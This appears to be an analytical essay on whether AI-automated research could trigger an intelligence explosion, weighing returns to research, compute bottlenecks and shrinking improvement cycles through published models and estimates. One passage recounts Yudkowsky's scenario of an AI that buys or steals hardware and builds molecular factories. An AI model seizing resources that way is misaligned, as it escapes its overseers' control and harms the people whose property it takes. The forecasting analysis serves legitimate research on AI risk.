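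Yudkowsky uses the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor only to illustrate a threshold. Fermi's team drew out a control rod six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the count would keep climbing. Someone who had seen only the earlier counts would have expected another plateau, but Fermi could calculate how many new neutrons each neutron would produce. Nobody can make the equivalent calculation for AI research. So even if past gains from AI-assisted research have each levelled off, that is only weak evidence that the next one will.

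### Harder discoveries and better researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers can't escape this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

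A defender of the intelligence explosion can accept that improvements get harder to find. As Thorstad acknowledges, that claim is about what a fixed amount of research produces. In an intelligence explosion, the amount of research grows because the researchers become more numerous and more capable. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work. Writing and printing had this effect by letting more people work in parallel and sparing them from repeating what others had done.

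Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, shows how much difference this makes. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort, or a returns parameter, $r$, of around 5. (When effort grows steadily, yearly effort and total effort to date double at the same pace.) So returns were far above the threshold of 1 even in a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. This didn't lead to an explosion because humans did nearly all the chip research, so doubling the number of transistors on a chip didn't double the amount of research.

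Thorstad's case then depends mostly on another objection, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

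Part of the problem is the choice of scale. Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a lead of 400 points always means odds of about ten to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. This reply doesn't apply to weather forecasts, and Thorstad asks defenders for a better measure of intelligence. But they may not need one. To assess the returns premise, they only need to know how much more AI research gets done when software efficiency doubles, and they can measure that research by the time it would otherwise have taken.

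Thorstad's remaining objections concern limits. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can go faster and the rest can't, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These points are sound, but we can't tell from them how near the limits are, and the second applies to hardware, whereas the explosion that most people now debate would come from software. A shortage of computing power could still hold back software research, but that is a separate premise. Thorstad also says that algorithms may already be close to the best achievable. There was evidently some room left, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

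The strongest remaining part of the objection is its demand for evidence that fast growth would last. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and directs the argument at growth across many orders of magnitude. The objection is therefore strong against scenarios in which AI surpasses humans as far as humans surpass mice, but considerably weaker against those in which AI produces ten years of progress in one.

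### What different values of r would mean

In a 2025 paper that did much to focus the debate on $r$, Eth and Davidson judged from past progress in software that $r$ could well be above 1, though they treated its value as very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the historical estimates imply progress would slow if the research workforce stayed the same size. Any acceleration therefore has to come from better software adding to the workforce.

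In the simplest version, research labour is proportional to software efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few take the following times.

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
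| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 31 years |

In every row, each doubling needs more research than the last. Even when $r$ is 2, it needs about 1.4 times as much. By this arithmetic, the infinitely many doublings after the fifth in that row would take a little over seven months in total.

The totals are still close in the early columns. Two doublings take 20.5 months when $r$ is 2 and 24 months when it is 1, and an outsider could easily miss that difference or put it down to a good year. Most of the warning time would have passed by the time the totals were far apart.

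The table simplifies by assuming that AI does all the research and never runs short of computing power for experiments. It also assumes that every gain takes effect immediately, although a company first has to train the next model. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time between model generations shrinks rapidly towards zero.

The assumption that twice the efficiency means twice the research is less obvious and at least as important. If a model needs half as much computing power, its owner may be able to run twice as many copies, but the copies may get in each other's way. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and compute brings more and more loss and repetition. It cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that progress gets harder as the science of intelligence advances.

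Finally, $r$ probably won't stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some algorithms much more than with others, producing what they call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the computation, and AI can improve only one. However good the AI gets, the total computation can't fall by more than half. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop, unless AI learned to improve the other process. Individual algorithms can also approach a limit. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip.

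### How much research a better model adds

Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption about labour with something measurable. In their model, progress in software speeds up by itself if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how strongly AI capability responds to software efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how strongly total research effort responds to capability. The simple version above in effect assumes that their product is exactly 1.

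They set $r$ to 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and the research going into it have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability in points on Epoch's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point has to increase research by at least 15 per cent to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the switch had made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

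They estimate that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency gives a company about one and a half times as much research, but it needs twice as much to keep pace with the growing difficulty, so successive doublings would take 12, 16 and 22 months.

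On these numbers there is no runaway progress yet, but a modest adjustment could reverse that conclusion. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It also covers only the work that people do, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller. Both points, however, suggest that the true figure is even further below the threshold.

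Other changes push the opposite way. The 9 per cent is an average over a period that began with almost no benefit. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is probably rising. The value of $r$ is just as uncertain. They rely on a study that put progress in algorithms at threefold a year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold for all the methods that go into a model. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, $r$ is lower than these estimates suggest.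 In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

Even a loop that passed the test might improve only some abilities. An AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper, which is easy to check, without getting much better at work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Software efficiency would then grow faster and faster while most of the economy changed little.

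### Naam's estimate of the shortfall

In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply a gap of less than a factor of two.

The two estimates are closer than they appear. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the gap is five to ten times if AI has made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times as productive. The lower range is plausible, because technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, and people tend to overstate how much their tools help them. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how far to trust engineers' reports of their own productivity.

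Naam's central assumption is that returns diminish at every step of the loop, even when AI does all the research. Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's data about its models' work on internal research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was also about 15 minutes, both in July and across the first seven months of the year. Based on Epoch's index, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach about four hours on METR's coding tasks. Naam grants that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain. In Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

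This is good evidence about automation but less direct evidence about returns. A model that needs human help every half hour can still double a researcher's output, and $r$ concerns what that output is worth. A company could have a very high $r$ while its agents had poor autonomy, in which case the explosion would depend on better agents. Naam calls for better data and says that forecasters, perhaps including Naam, have repeatedly underestimated AI.

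In the October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam considers whether using many agents could make up the difference. Naam argues that agents working in parallel finish a large set of problems sooner, but that their ability to solve harder problems levels off quickly as more are added. If so, the table's assumption about labour is much too generous. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people attribute to a swarm of agents, counts against this view because the problem was among the hardest there are, though a mathematical proof is also unusually easy to check.

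The published arguments on the other side mostly rely on different evidence. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the same blog, cites two of them against Naam. One relies on METR's investigation of Anthropic, which attributed perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration to AI. If that is right, it refutes one of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, but not the estimate, since a loop can be strong enough to speed up progress and still too weak to sustain the acceleration. METR's finding also depends on private data and on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

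The other comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly excelled. In both, Patel says, a tireless and highly capable worker can make many easy discoveries. That may well be true, and it would make for a dramatic year or two, but the easy discoveries would run out, so Patel's argument supports a short burst of progress better than an explosion. The same post reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with Moore's law, that finding doesn't settle whether $r$ is above 1.

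### The five checks applied to returns

Chalmers's chain, Bostrom's equation and Yudkowsky's fizzle all do well on the first check because they target the returns premise. Chalmers's chain also does well on the second check, since only the size of the gain can vary. Yudkowsky's scenario of a full explosion does badly on the second check. The AI rewrites its software, buys or steals hardware, works out how proteins fold and builds molecular factories, so a reader who finds the ending believable can't tell which step was responsible.

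Background conditions cause more trouble. Bostrom's argument depended on constant research effort, and because Bostrom stated this condition, Thorstad could show that it was false. The Turing example leaves its condition unstated, and its conclusion depends on the date. If Turing is replaced with a chip designer in 2014, the example shows that the same percentage gain takes eighteen times the effort it once did.

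On the fifth check, none of the verdicts comes from logic alone. Chalmers assumed that the ratio between generations stays constant, Bostrom assumed that improvement gets easier, and the fizzle scenario depends on improvement getting exponentially harder. In each case, the assumption determines the outcome. Together, the cases do show what to measure, namely $r$ and the amount of extra research that a better model supplies. Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could publish to help measure these, including how much computing power went into each new model and how they divide their research budgets. They would also like companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they suggest a cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice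 the computing power, or both.

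## Whether a shortage of computing power holds research back

The calculations about returns assumed that AI researchers have all the compute they need for experiments, but real companies ration it. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland published a thought experiment about this limit, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, in which three imaginary companies have the same total compute but very different amounts of research labour.

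| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading company that has hired fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

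NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each work fifty times as fast as a human.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they infer that AutomatedCorp would make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about twenty times. Anyone who thinks that slower and weaker staff would cripple a company, but that faster and better staff would barely help it, has to explain why the benefits of labour run out at roughly the level of the people AI companies now employ.

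Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several possible explanations. To compensate for the work that large teams duplicate, they made the cut in staff fivefold and the increase fiftyfold. They concede that a week is a particularly awkward length of time for people, who need much of it to get started. SlowCorp also loses its few star researchers, who may matter more than everyone else, whereas AutomatedCorp gains more people of a kind that NormalCorp already has.

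The most important explanation is that labour and compute may be in balance at NormalCorp, like water and land on a farm. A farm that loses 99 per cent of its water loses most of its wheat, but a hundred times as much water wouldn't produce much more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much for AI. The compute behind AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and they think this rules out the idea that labour and compute work well together only in some narrow range. They also imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans and have only median researchers. The aliens could worry that faster minds would hardly help, but they would be wrong, because NormalCorp is a huge improvement on what they have.

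The alien thought experiment is a good reply to someone who merely assumes that humans are at the limit. It is weaker against someone with evidence about the balance between researchers and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and would have little reason to buy another, but real AI companies keep spending enormous sums on chips, so they evidently don't think they are in the aliens' position.

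### How far labour can replace compute

Economists have a standard formula for this problem. Let $L$ be research labour and $C$ be compute, and set both to 1 at today's level. Then

$$\text{research} = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When $\rho$ is 1, they are interchangeable. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $\sqrt{LC}$, and more labour always helps, though less and less. When $\rho$ is negative, each input needs the other. With $C$ fixed at 1, the term $L^\rho$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$ times its present pace. That ceiling is 2 when $\rho$ is −1 and 32 when $\rho$ is −0.2.

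| Research labour | Pace if $\rho = -1$ | Pace if $\rho = -0.2$ | Pace if $\rho = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Double | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit |

Automating research would speed up progress only modestly in the first of these worlds, but in the second it could compress decades of progress into a year. Doubling a research team, however, would speed up progress by a third in one world and two-fifths in the other, and nobody can measure research well enough to notice the difference. People's intuitions about research come from changes of that size, so someone who imagines a million brilliant researchers and feels sure that progress would be "much faster" can't tell from experience whether it would be twice as fast or 32 times as fast.

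The formula also implies that, if labour and compute are in balance now, the more research slows when labour is cut, the less it speeds up when labour is added. This is the opposite of what the thought experiment suggests. Cutting labour to a hundredth makes research about 50 times slower when $\rho$ is −1, 17 times slower when it is −0.2 and 10 times slower when it is 0, while multiplying labour by a hundred makes it about 2, 6 and 10 times faster. In each case the slowdown times the speed-up is 100. The two are equal only when $\rho$ is 0, and people disagree about whether it is close to 0. Greenblatt and Lifland can reply that labour and compute may not be in balance, but the argument then needs data on where AI companies actually stand.

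### Two ways to read the companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for the answer in AI companies' past spending. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other.

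Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which equals $1/(1-\rho)$. A value above 1 means labour can make up for a lack of compute without limit, and a value below 1 means it can do so only up to a point. Their first model, which uses compute as the input, gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58.

The second model uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Compute got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative. This model gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion could then happen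 only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that even a fixed staff of humans could cause it. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The same data suggest either that an explosion is possible or that it is very unlikely, depending on what counts as an input. Neither model is clearly right. The first relies on better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of the largest AI models shouldn't have changed the answer. Doing so changed it completely.

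The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. They tried several variations and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The second model's estimate stays near or below zero, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first model's estimate fell to 0.89, crossing the threshold. With equal weights, that would put the ceiling at roughly 300 times the present pace. A ceiling that high would hardly matter in practice, but the change shows how much the sign of $\rho$ depends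 on choices about the data.

### Why compute limits might bind late

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages. The main objection draws on the rest of the economy, where economists' estimates of $\rho$, which measures how easily labour and physical capital can replace each other, run from about −1.2 to −0.15. If AI research had a $\rho$ of −0.4, one estimate for American manufacturing, its pace could rise to at most about six times today's.

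Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to an intelligence explosion. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. The estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory within weeks. Davidson also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would make progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its top employee rather than its median one. The economic estimates leave out improvements of this kind altogether, though the sixfold figure is only eight people's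 guess, and a real company would gain less because it already has its top researchers.

A better argument is that researchers need experiments, and software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow together, and a fixed supply of chips no longer caps progress. A critic can answer, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, that only experiments near the largest scale count. Better algorithms don't add any of those, because they improve the largest model by the same factor. Davidson replies that if this were right, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the previous decade. Training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so fewer experiments near the largest scale were possible, but progress in algorithms didn't slow down.

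That reply makes the most extreme bottleneck hard to believe, but the research workforce was also growing and could have made up for a milder shortage. There is also some evidence that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), which describes work at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale are the ones that need the most compute to find and confirm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only as training runs grew, and software progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop.

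A commenter on the slow-company post gives a more concrete version, asking whether anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2. Those models may have been too weak for the experiments to reveal anything. One reply in the discussion is that a company with very fast researchers could aim for a smaller model. It might use a thousandth of the training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms, and make up for it by improving algorithms much faster at the smaller scale. This strategy seems reasonable if the smaller models are already good enough to learn from, which is much more plausible for today's models than for GPT-2.

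Davidson also expects AI researchers to design better experiments and to stop unpromising ones early. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement in experimental research, provides some direct evidence. It ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, plus a fourth set-up that made the model keep thinking during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model made more progress with its experimental compute when it thought more, so thinking can replace some compute. But research output also rises with labour when $\rho$ is −1, so the gains would have to continue over a much wider range of reasoning effort to show that the ceiling is high.

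Davidson concludes that $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because a ceiling on research speed below ten times the present pace seems implausible. Davidson bases that judgement on a list of what abundant AI labour could do and on conversations with AI researchers, so it depends on the same kind of intuition as the slow company thought experiment. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 per cent even with compute bottlenecks. The definition of an explosion is demanding, because it requires software progress alone to deliver, in less than a year, the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

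### A bottleneck without a ceiling

A shortage of compute can prevent runaway progress even if research has no maximum speed. When $\rho$ is 0, doubling labour always speeds up research, but the gain depends on labour's weight in the formula. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, labour's weight is about one-third, so doubling labour alone multiplies research by the cube root of 2, or 1.26. This also cuts the effective value of the returns parameter, $r$, to a third of the usual estimate. At OpenAI, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold while software efficiency roughly tripled, which gives an $r$ of about 0.96 before the correction and 0.32 after it. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are below 1 after the correction.

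Davidson can object that if experiments came to need less compute, effective compute would grow too and cancel the correction. The dispute about large experiments therefore matters even to people who don't believe in a ceiling. It also affects Davidson's own range. When $\rho$ is −0.2 and labour has grown a thousandfold, research is ten times faster, but another doubling of labour adds only about 14 per cent. The feedback loop could therefore already be weakening while progress is still very fast.

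Other models leave this problem out. Tadepalli's, for example, includes only the compute needed to run the AI researchers, so the large gains it allows from automation depend on the assumption that experiments don't slow research down.

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing a formula. In the paper METR presented in a July 2026 note, they argue that nobody understands how people, AI and experiments combine, but that it may be possible to measure how much a slightly better model adds to research now. They still have to assume that all the inputs can be combined into a single index of research effort, that progress has been steady, and that companies divide their budgets efficiently.

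On those assumptions, one more point of AI capability speeds up research by the share of a company's research spending that goes to running AI workers, multiplied by a number that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15 per cent gain in research per point. To reach it, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI workers if the number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. That is a stronger reason than engineers' reports of their own productivity to doubt that the threshold has already been passed, although the older studies may not describe current models well.

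A measurement like this describes the present, and compute could become a tighter constraint as AI labour gets cheaper. The supply of compute can also grow, because companies can spend the money they earn from better AI on chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this as another feedback loop, but it works more slowly than software improvements and depends on politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to the website Globaia's summary of its November 2026 assessment, METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic over the following 12 months.

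### From eight times the code to the pace of research

Anthropic's figures on merged code allow an estimate of how much AI has already added to research labour. In July 2026, Kwa applied the same kind of formula to one researcher's job, with coding and everything else as the two inputs. Suppose coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else. If $\rho$ is 0, eight times as much code multiplies the researcher's output by $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83.

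The value of $\rho$ makes surprisingly little difference here. If coding and other work are poor substitutes for each other ($\rho = -1$), researchers with fast tools spend less time coding. Producing eight times as much code would then require tools that make coding about 23 times faster, and the time saved would raise total output 2.75-fold. If the two are easy to substitute ($\rho$ around 0.67), researchers code almost all day, so the tools need to make coding only 4.2 times faster, and total output rises 3.07-fold. The estimates are this close partly by luck, because the effect of $\rho$ nearly cancels out when code output has grown by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

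Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. Correcting for the middle of that range reduces Kwa's figure to about 2. The estimate would also be too high if researchers write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, or spend more time coding because AI has made it fun. But if AI made the rest of the job just 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

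Kwa converts researchers' output into the pace of research with Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. If researchers become 2.83 times as productive, research goes 1.77 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress. By this formula, a doubling would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive.

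That formula assumes $\rho$ is 0, and the available evidence can't confirm that assumption. With equal weights, a 2.83-fold gain in labour speeds up research 1.48-fold if $\rho$ is −1, 1.64-fold if it is −0.2 and 1.68-fold if it is 0. Even a perfect measurement of researchers' productivity would leave all three values possible. Anthropic would have to know its pace of research to within 2 or 3 per cent to tell a $\rho$ of −0.2 from a $\rho$ of 0.

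### The five checks applied to bottlenecks

The slow-company argument rightly focuses on the bottleneck premise, and Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a large initial speed-up could still fade as discoveries get harder. They also state their assumptions unusually carefully. For instance, they specify that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its compute to run its researchers, and they assume that these researchers have ideas as varied as a human group's.

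The argument does worse at varying one thing at a time, because working time, staff numbers, talent and the number of chips running at once all differ between the companies. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore that AutomatedCorp could train a model for five years, but that is hard when the table gives the company fifty years to work. A cleaner version would change only how fast the researchers think.

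Changing one detail of the SlowCorp thought experiment especially weakens the argument drawn from it. If SlowCorp's industry had always had slow researchers and abundant chips, it would probably have learned to search automatically through huge numbers of designs and to finish training runs in a day. SlowCorp might then be only five times slower than NormalCorp instead of ten. This smaller slowdown means that AutomatedCorp would gain less by Greenblatt and Lifland's reasoning, but more by the substitution formula with the inputs in balance.

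The tenfold slowdown is a guess. The formula's ceilings follow from algebra once $\rho$ is chosen, but the best attempt to measure $\rho$ gave two incompatible answers. Ho and Whitfill suggest a more direct test, which is to check how often methods discovered in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, Whitfill and Wu's first model is closer to the truth, and compute is a much weaker constraint. But testing this at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

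## Whether each round of improvement can keep getting shorter

Even with high returns and plenty of chips, takeoff is fast only if each round of improvement takes little time. The oldest argument that the rounds would keep getting shorter imagines AI researchers who run on the computers they improve. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and then AI systems take over the research. Two years later they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them only one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on. These times have a finite sum:

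$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth.

### Researchers who run on their own computers

This tidy version is Ord's retelling of an idea from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years. The loop in the original adds researchers and doesn't make them faster. Cheaper computers let people buy more artificial computer scientists, who make computers cheaper still. Let $c$ be the size of the research community, human and artificial, and $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Then

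$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = 0.173\,c$$

where $R$ is the rate of spending. When $R$ is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have. The number 0.173 gives the four-year doubling when humans work alone, and the doubling time falls to two years once AI has doubled the community.

The community becomes infinite after 4.62 years if $R$ is 1, after 11.11 years if it is 0.1 and after 21.51 years if it is 0.01. Spending a hundred times less makes this take less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop. Solomonoff didn't expect the community to become infinite, since he thought that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted only that it would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. His main doubt was whether new technologies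 would keep arriving to replace the transistor and the integrated circuit, as those had replaced the vacuum tube.

The best-known form of the argument is in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In the passage that Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work (two years as the researchers experience them). After ten doublings, the AI researchers have done 20 years of work, while less than four years have passed outside. Yudkowsky dated the singularity to 2021 by working out when computers would match the estimated processing power of a human brain. That date was wrong, which counts against the idea that processing power is all human-level AI needs, but not against the loop itself, which starts only when AI can do the research.

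In a later version, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguishes researchers who use computers from researchers who run on them. He guesses that if Intel's human engineers received sealed computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling might take them 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers were software and received chips six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast. A technical obstacle that would take human engineers ten years to overcome would then take them about eight weeks.

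Moore's law could mean that chips improve with calendar time or with the time researchers spend thinking. The historical record can't show which, because human brains have always run at the same speed. Yudkowsky reasonably prefers the second interpretation, but he then has to assume that the engineers' robots, sensors, factories and customers speed up along with their minds. He calls the whole scenario unrealistic and offers it only to show how a strong feedback loop changes a growth curve.

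The roboticist Hans Moravec examined whether the conclusion needed this much optimism. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) first assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. Computing power then reaches infinity in a finite time. It still does so if it grows only as the square of knowledge, for example because each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Moravec got an ordinary exponential only when total computing power grew in proportion to knowledge.

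*Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson 1999) quotes an objection from Hal Finney, who had presented similar equations, that diminishing returns would set in and that a growing number of computers and people would lose effort to coordination. These are doubts about returns, and for chips they make less difference to the loop than one might expect. If the returns parameter, $r$, is about 5, as Moore's law suggests, each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the one before instead of half as long, so the loop reaches infinity after 4.7 years instead of 4. The loop's treatment of time is a more serious weakness.

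### Growth that speeds up without reaching infinity

Most recent models of self-improving AI use some version of the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

where $A$ is the AI's capability or efficiency and $k$ is a constant. When $p$ is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When $p$ is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. (For a company whose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $p$ is $2 - 1/r$, so a returns parameter of 2 corresponds to a $p$ of 1.5.)

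If each doubling time is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction, the total time is finite, even for infinitely many doublings. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 99 per cent as long as the one before, all the doublings together take a hundred years. So whenever this equation gives faster-than-exponential growth, it also gives a date on which growth becomes infinite. Ord points out that this date results from the choice of equation.

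Replacing $A^p$ with $A \log A$ is enough to remove it. The growth rate is then proportional to $\log A$, which increases by the same amount with every doubling, so the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼. These fractions also keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit.
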